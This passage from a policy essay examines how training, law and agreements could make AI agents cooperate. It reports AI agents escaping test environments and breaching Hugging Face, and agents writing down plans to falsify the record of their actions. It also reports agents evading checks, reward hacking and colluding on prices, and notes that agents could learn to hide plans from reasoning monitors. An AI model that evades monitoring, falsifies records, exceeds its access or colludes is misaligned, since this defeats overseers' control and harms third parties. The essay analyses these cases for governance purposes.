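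Outside training, OpenAI is restricting network access and isolating risky work more strictly. It has expanded automated monitoring of agents' written reasoning and aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a problem coming to light. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

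Such monitoring depends on agents continuing to write down what they intend. METR found that in July agents freely wrote down their intention to falsify the record of their actions and showed no sign of trying to disguise their reasoning, perhaps because OpenAI tries not to train its models on that reasoning. If a future reward penalised what agents wrote in their reasoning as well as what they did, they could learn to leave their plans out.

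## What law and international agreements can require

Training makes an agent cooperative only if its developer wants it to be. A law can bind developers that don't, and an agreement can cover companies and governments that aren't subject to the same laws. The most direct rule would require every AI agent to cooperate, and two researchers have simulated its possible effects.

### A rule that every agent must cooperate

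*Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents* (Hintze and Adami, 2024) compares this rule with two alternatives in a public goods game. Five players each contribute 1 unit or nothing, and the pot grows by a factor of r instead of doubling. Each contributed unit returns r / 5 to the player who contributed it, so the player gets the whole unit back only when r is at least 5.

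The simulated people were very simple. Each of the 1,024 had nothing but a probability of contributing. People who earned more were more likely to pass their probability on to the next generation, and a random new value occasionally replaced it. After 10,000 generations, Hintze and Adami checked how large r had to be before people usually contributed. They then let AI agents take the places of some of the four players around each person, under one of three policies:

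- Mandated cooperation: the agents always contribute.
- User control: each person sets how likely the agents around them are to contribute.
- Mirroring: the agents are as likely to contribute as the person they are playing with.

Under mandated cooperation, total contributions rose only by what the agents put in. People were no more willing to contribute than before, because they got the same share of the agents' units whether they contributed or not. The four-player game from the first section, where the pot doubles, works the same way. An agent that always gives 10 units adds 5 to everyone's income. A person who gives 10 gets 5 back and loses the other 5, however many agents contribute.

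When people controlled the agents, they set the agents to contribute but kept defecting themselves. Michigan State University's announcement of the research, *Study asks: can AI make society less selfish?*, claims that this made the situation worse. The paper supports only the weaker conclusion that people needed as large an r as before to start contributing.

Mirroring was the only policy that changed people's behaviour. If k is the number of other players and ρ (rho) is the share of them that are mirroring agents, contributing pays when

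r ≥ (k + 1) / (ρk + 1).

For the five-player game, this gives:

| Share of the other players that mirror | Smallest r at which contributing pays |
| --- | --- |
| None | 5 |
| 25% | 2.5 |
| 50% | 1.67 |
| 75% | 1.25 |
| All | 1 |

When a person contributes to a group with mirroring agents, the agents contribute too. In the four-player game, a person who gives 10 units alongside one mirroring agent adds 20 to the pot. Those 20 units double to 40, and the person's quarter is 10, the same amount they gave. With two mirroring agents, they get back 15. Other people's contributions don't change this calculation, because the person receives a share of them whether or not they give anything themselves.

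### What a simulation can show about policy

The formula follows from the payoffs alone, and the simulation confirms that a population whose members copy successful strategies will respond to those payoffs. This is good evidence against one argument for requiring agents to cooperate, that their generosity will make it worthwhile for people to be generous too. It won't in any game where everyone gets an equal share regardless of who contributed. The requirement could still be worthwhile for the agents' own contributions.

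The result for user control depends on the model's assumption that people lose nothing when the agents they control contribute. Hintze and Adami give the example of a driver joining a busy road who benefits when other people's self-driving cars give way. The assumption doesn't hold for an agent that contributes its own user's money. The result is therefore a warning about people who can shift the burden of contributing onto somebody else's agent, and has little relevance to ordinary personal assistants.

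Mirroring also works less well in a group with several people. In the simulation, every agent copies one person, and only that person's payoff counts. If each agent instead contributed the average of what the people in its group contribute, a person who gives 1 unit in the four-player game with three people and one agent would add a third of a unit to the agent's contribution and get back only 0.67. With two people and two agents, the person would break even. In general, a person recovers their contribution only if the multiplier is at least as large as the number of people in the group. A mirroring rule might therefore help one driver among several self-driving cars but do little for a budget shared by fifty colleagues. The rule would also have to specify what agents do when there is no person to copy.

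Hintze and Adami acknowledge that people respond to emotions and social norms as well as payoffs, and that real agents would sometimes misread what a person did. Experiments with people still suggest that unconditional generosity is a poor way to win cooperation. In *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024), 1,152 people played social dilemmas with selfish, cooperative or fair language-model agents, and could talk to them first. Only the fair agents got people to cooperate about as often as people do with each other, even though these agents sometimes broke their promises.

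Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Normative Equivalence in human–AI Cooperation*, had groups of three people and one bot play a repeated public goods game. They concluded that cooperation in such groups depends on how members behave and not on whether they are human. If so, existing research on reciprocity among people is a reasonable guide to how people will treat AI agents.

A legal duty to cooperate would also have to specify who should benefit. In a market like the one Anthropic simulated, a statute that only required agents to cooperate would make a new seller join the price-fixing, and one that required agents to mirror each other would make it copy whatever the other sellers charged.

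### What a rule can govern

Lawmakers can regulate an agent's disposition, its conduct, how it is tested or what its developer discloses. Suppose an agent runs jobs on a budget it shares with other people's agents. A rule about disposition would require it to give weight to the other users' interests. A rule about conduct would forbid it from canceling their jobs without consent. A testing rule would require the developer to measure how often the agent cancels jobs this way, and a disclosure rule would require the developer to publish the result.

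Dispositions are the hardest of these to regulate because an inspector has to infer them, and asking the agent is not enough. For example, the model that Baines and colleagues trained to assign voyages fairly kept endorsing its charter after it had mostly stopped following it.

Conduct leaves more evidence, and courts have long experience of judging it, but a conduct rule covers only what its drafters described. Competition law in most countries forbids sellers to agree on prices but generally allows a seller to look at a rival's public prices and match them. Anthropic's simulated sellers agreed on prices when they had a private channel and matched each other's public prices when they did not. Price matching can hurt customers just as much but would be much harder to prosecute. An agent trained to take customers' losses into account might avoid both practices.

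Hinton, who also wants AI to be trained to have a maternal instinct, advised US state legislators in July 2026 to make developers disclose how they test their models for good behaviour. Thagard doubts that machines can care at all and would rather rely on regulation than on a trained instinct. A disclosure rule is useful on either view, because it lets customers, researchers and rival companies criticise a weak test without requiring lawmakers to define good behaviour.

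A good disclosure rule would make developers explain how closely the training resembled the test, which matters for results like Claude Haiku 4.5's perfect score on the blackmail test. It would also need to cover failed tests and abandoned versions, or companies could publish only their best results. Even full disclosure wouldn't help if a system behaved well only because it recognised the test.

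California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as signed in September 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Under the Act, "catastrophic" applies only to events such as more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. An agent that exhausts a shared budget would fall far below that threshold, so a developer could comply fully without testing whether its agents cooperate.

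### The EU's duties for general-purpose models

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models cover the language models that companies build agents on. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, every provider has to draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content. None of these duties concerns how the model behaves.

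Providers of the most advanced models have extra duties because such models may pose a "systemic risk". Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires them to:

- evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks that come from developing, selling or using it;
- document serious incidents and report them without undue delay, along with possible remedies.

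Only the duty to reduce risks could change how a company trains its agents, though the company can choose the method. The duty covers uncooperative agents only if they pose a systemic risk, which the EU AI Act defines as one that comes from the high-impact capabilities of these models, significantly affects the EU market and can spread at scale. One assistant that reserved every restaurant table in a town would not meet that definition. A regulator would have a stronger case if millions of assistants hoarded appointments, or if sellers' agents kept prices high across a continent.

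A code of practice fills in some of the details, and its safety chapter contains the closest thing in these rules to a provision on dispositions. The law firm BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that an appendix lists possible sources of systemic risk, including a model's capabilities, such as hacking, and its "propensities", such as misalignment with human intent and lawlessness. A developer that follows the code must therefore consider what its model tends to do as well as what it can do. But an agent can obey the law and do exactly what its user wants while still defecting in every social dilemma it faces.

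Signing the code is voluntary. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that companies have a strong incentive to sign, because regulators will presume that a company which adheres to the code complies with the Act. Companies that don't sign have to show compliance in some other way.

### Who checks, and what follows a breach

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, a year after they began to apply. It can now evaluate models and restrict access to them, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Commission's AI Office does this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before the powers took effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

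The AI Office began by sending model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions about Article 55 for those whose models pose a systemic risk. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers, adds that the office has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. Both channels could matter for cooperation, because the people an agent harms are often not its users and have no contract with its developer under which to complain.

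Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, a provider that breaks the rules, misleads the Commission or refuses it access to a model risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million. If it thinks it has only a 10% chance of being caught, its expected loss is €60 million, and a breach that saves it more than that looks profitable. Better detection can deter as much as a bigger fine, so the size of the evaluation unit matters.

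The Commission also has a penalty that a rich company can't simply treat as a cost. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier, answering a question about OpenAI's agents, told reporters on 11 September that in extreme cases it can "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

The July attack on Hugging Face has already tested the reporting duty. In November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped from their test environments. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that she also said companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

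Rules based on reporting are limited because a developer can report only what it has noticed. BCLP gives the deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach as five days. OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity until six days after the attack ended. A duty to monitor agents well enough to notice such incidents would help more than a shorter deadline would. Virkkunen told reporters that requests for information always come first and that formal investigations are also possible.

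### The White House Accord

The US federal government has chosen voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's term for AI. The companies agreed to four layers of oversight: internal controls, an internal team to check that the controls work, an external auditor and review by the board. The controls are meant to monitor models during training and use, and to stop them from hacking or gaining unintended access, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

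The Accord now has a timetable. After meeting the companies on 3 December, the White House announced that they would form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce a process for the controls by the end of 2026. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards and will "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House as saying that the controls will monitor "the alignment of models around critical areas". Monitoring alignment comes close to governing dispositions, but each company decides what alignment means, and the stated purpose of the controls is to keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. If these controls had been working in July, they might have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, but they would not make an agent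 share a budget.

The companies choose and pay the auditors. A company that misses a deadline breaks no law, because the Accord creates no legally binding rules, as Kanchwala (2026) notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. When the companies signed, the White House was considering giving it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026). Publicity may still have some effect, since each of the six companies that announced the same deadlines would be embarrassed to be the only one to miss them.

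| Rule | What it mainly governs | Who checks | What follows a breach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, most advanced models | Testing, risk reduction and incident reports | The Commission's AI Office | Fines of up to 3% of turnover; in extreme cases, recall |
| California's 2025 Act | Disclosure and incident reports | State officials | Civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
| White House Accord | Internal controls and audits | Auditors the companies hire, and their boards | No legal penalty |

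None of the three requires an agent to give anything up for someone else's benefit. They help cooperation mainly indirectly, by giving outsiders, or at least auditors, some chance of finding out how an agent behaves before it does a great deal of harm.

### Restraint among developers

Developers also face a social dilemma. Each might prefer that all of them slow down until they understand their systems better, but a company that slows down alone loses customers, staff and investors to the others. With the payoffs from the first section, two developers get 3 each if both slow down and 1 each if neither does. If only one slows down, it gets 0 and its rival gets 5.

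Anthropic's safety policy once included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. This was unconditional cooperation, which a rival can exploit by continuing its own development. Anthropic dropped the pledge in a new version of the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that, under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It now expects to pause mainly when pausing would put it at little disadvantage. That is a reasonable response to its incentives, but if every developer adopts the same policy, those that are level with each other will all continue development.

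A promise to pause if the others do would be closer to tit-for-tat, but it has two weaknesses. Each company has to know whether its rivals have paused, and a training run in a private data centre is easy to hide. Tit-for-tat also depends on being able to retaliate in a later round, and a betrayed company may never get that chance if a few months' lead could decide the contest, as some developers fear.

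The payoffs may be less harsh than this, because a developer that races ahead alone may cause a disaster that also harms itself. Suppose this risk lowers the lone racer's payoff from 5 to 2. Each developer then does better by pausing if its rival pauses, and by carrying on if its rival carries on. If a developer thinks its rival will pause with probability p, pausing is worth 3p and carrying on is worth 2p + (1 − p), so pausing is better when p is above one half. In this version, the developers mainly need a reason to trust each other, which outside auditors could provide. Much of the disagreement about pausing arises because developers differ on which of the two games they think they are in.

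The law can change the payoffs directly. Suppose a company that carries on pays a fine F if caught, which happens with probability q. In the original game, pausing becomes the better choice whatever the rival does once

q × F > 2.

With a 25% chance of detection, the fine has to exceed 8, which is more than the company could gain by racing alone. The Accord's four layers commit companies to controls and audits, but they include no fine and no duty to slow down.

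A national law also doesn't bind foreign rivals. If a government makes its own companies pause, they may get 0 while a foreign competitor gets 5, so the government faces the same dilemma its companies faced. Restraint by both countries would require an agreement between them. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports that Trump said at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November that the US opposes any "globalist" regulation of AI, and that he warned that regulation could hold back innovation.

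### The US–China dialogue

At a White House summit in September 2026, the US and China agreed to hold regular exchanges on the risks and benefits of AI (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed on a channel for communicating about incidents. Their official statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match almost word for word, except that the Chinese text uses "AI" wherever the American one uses "SI", for super intelligence.

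The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, gave more detail on the plans on 10 November. He expected the United States and China to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also warned against illusions about the differences between them.

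Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He also said that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. The Chinese news agency Xinhua gave a broader and vaguer account, in which Xi called for the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports both accounts.

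A rule requiring human control over strikes governs what armed forces do, and it would be extremely hard to verify. A foreign observer who sees a drone strike a target can't tell whether an officer approved the strike or a program chose it. An inspector with access to the records might find that an officer approved hundreds of strikes in an hour without examining any of them.

The incident channel has better prospects, because both sides usually gain from using it. If AI agents from one country attack systems in the other, a quick warning can keep the victim from mistaking an accident for an act of war. Sending a warning is embarrassing and reveals some of the sender's weaknesses, but the sender gives up little else. But a government can only warn about incidents it knows of, so the channel depends on domestic rules that require companies to monitor their agents and report incidents quickly.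 The governments would also need to agree on what counts as an incident.

None of this has yet limited what either country builds. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the Shenzhen meeting ended with promises of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. Days earlier, Washington had stepped up efforts to restrict China's access to AI technology, and Beijing had threatened to respond. The leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

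### Sharing methods for making AI benevolent

Hinton has proposed an agreement that would require less sacrifice than a pause. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, he called for an international network of institutes to study how to train AI to be benevolent. He argued that the methods for making AI good are largely separate from those for making it intelligent. If so, countries could share their methods for making AI good without giving away their lead in making it intelligent.

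Countries seem to have much stronger incentives to share safety methods than to restrain their own development, because a country can keep using a method it shares but gives up progress when it pauses. Suppose a country loses an advantage worth c by sharing a method and gains b from safer foreign systems. It benefits from sharing whenever b is greater than c, even if the other country shares nothing in return. Sharing is also easier to verify than restraint, because the recipient can test whether the method works.

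The argument depends on c being small, and the evidence on that is mixed. Sharing a collection of documents about well-behaved AI, like the one Tice and colleagues used, reveals nothing about how to build a more capable model. Training on that collection even lowered test scores slightly. Methods for preventing reward hacking, by contrast, have commercial and military value because they make agents more likely to do the work instead of faking it, so a government might well refuse to share them.

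Both countries also need to agree on what "benevolent" means. The same kind of training documents can instil very different values, as in Li and colleagues' cheese experiment. A shared method could therefore teach a system to care about people in general or to put one government's interests first, so the countries could still end up with agents that defect against each other.

The exchange of testing practices that Bessent described is the part of the current talks closest to Hinton's proposal. Tests are a sensible place to start because two countries can use the same test without agreeing on how to train for it. The tests could include social dilemmas in which each country's agents meet the other's. Stastny and colleagues' work on conflicting norms suggests that agents that behave well only with copies of themselves would fail such tests.

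### Comparing the three approaches

| | Training | Law | Agreements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage | Can affect everything an agent does, but only if its developer chooses to do it | Binds every developer in a jurisdiction, but only on matters the drafters specified | Can reach across borders, but binds only those who sign |
| Verifiability | Low, because an agent may behave better in tests than in use | Good for documents and reports, fair for conduct, poor for motives | Depends on how much access the parties give each other |
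| Speed | A developer can change its next model, or retrain a current one | Slow: the EU's duties took effect a year before anyone could enforce them | Quick to sign and slow to carry out |
| Typical failure | Later training or an unfamiliar situation weakens the disposition | Companies comply on paper, or regulators miss the breach | A party stops complying when restraint becomes expensive |

Law can help most by getting companies to adopt cooperative training. A company that trains its agents to consider others may lose customers to its rivals unless they all have to meet the same standard. The standard could cover how agents behave in tests, since behavior is easier to check than motives. A regulator could have an agent play with cooperators, defectors and copies of itself, in games where the players' choices can harm bystanders, and require it to cooperate with cooperators but not to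 join in harming others. Hintze and Adami's results are a good reason not to require unconditional contributions.

The law could also correct harmful norms that agents enforce among themselves, such as punishing a seller that cuts prices. A court or regulator can act for the customers, who have no part in those punishments.

Training covers cases that lawmakers did not foresee. No statute could list every shared calendar, queue or budget that an agent might exhaust, but a disposition to consider other users could apply to all of them. Training also makes rules easier to enforce. A regulator with 36 evaluators can't keep up with thousands of agents that look for ways around every check, as the agents in the July attack did, but it has a better chance if most agents try to comply and the evaluators can concentrate on the rest.

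Incident reports link law and international agreements most directly. OpenAI found only after the July attack that it had rewarded similar conduct in training. If developers had to report such findings to a regulator, governments could share the serious ones through channels like the one between the United States and China. Other developers could then check their own training for the same rewards before their agents attacked anyone.
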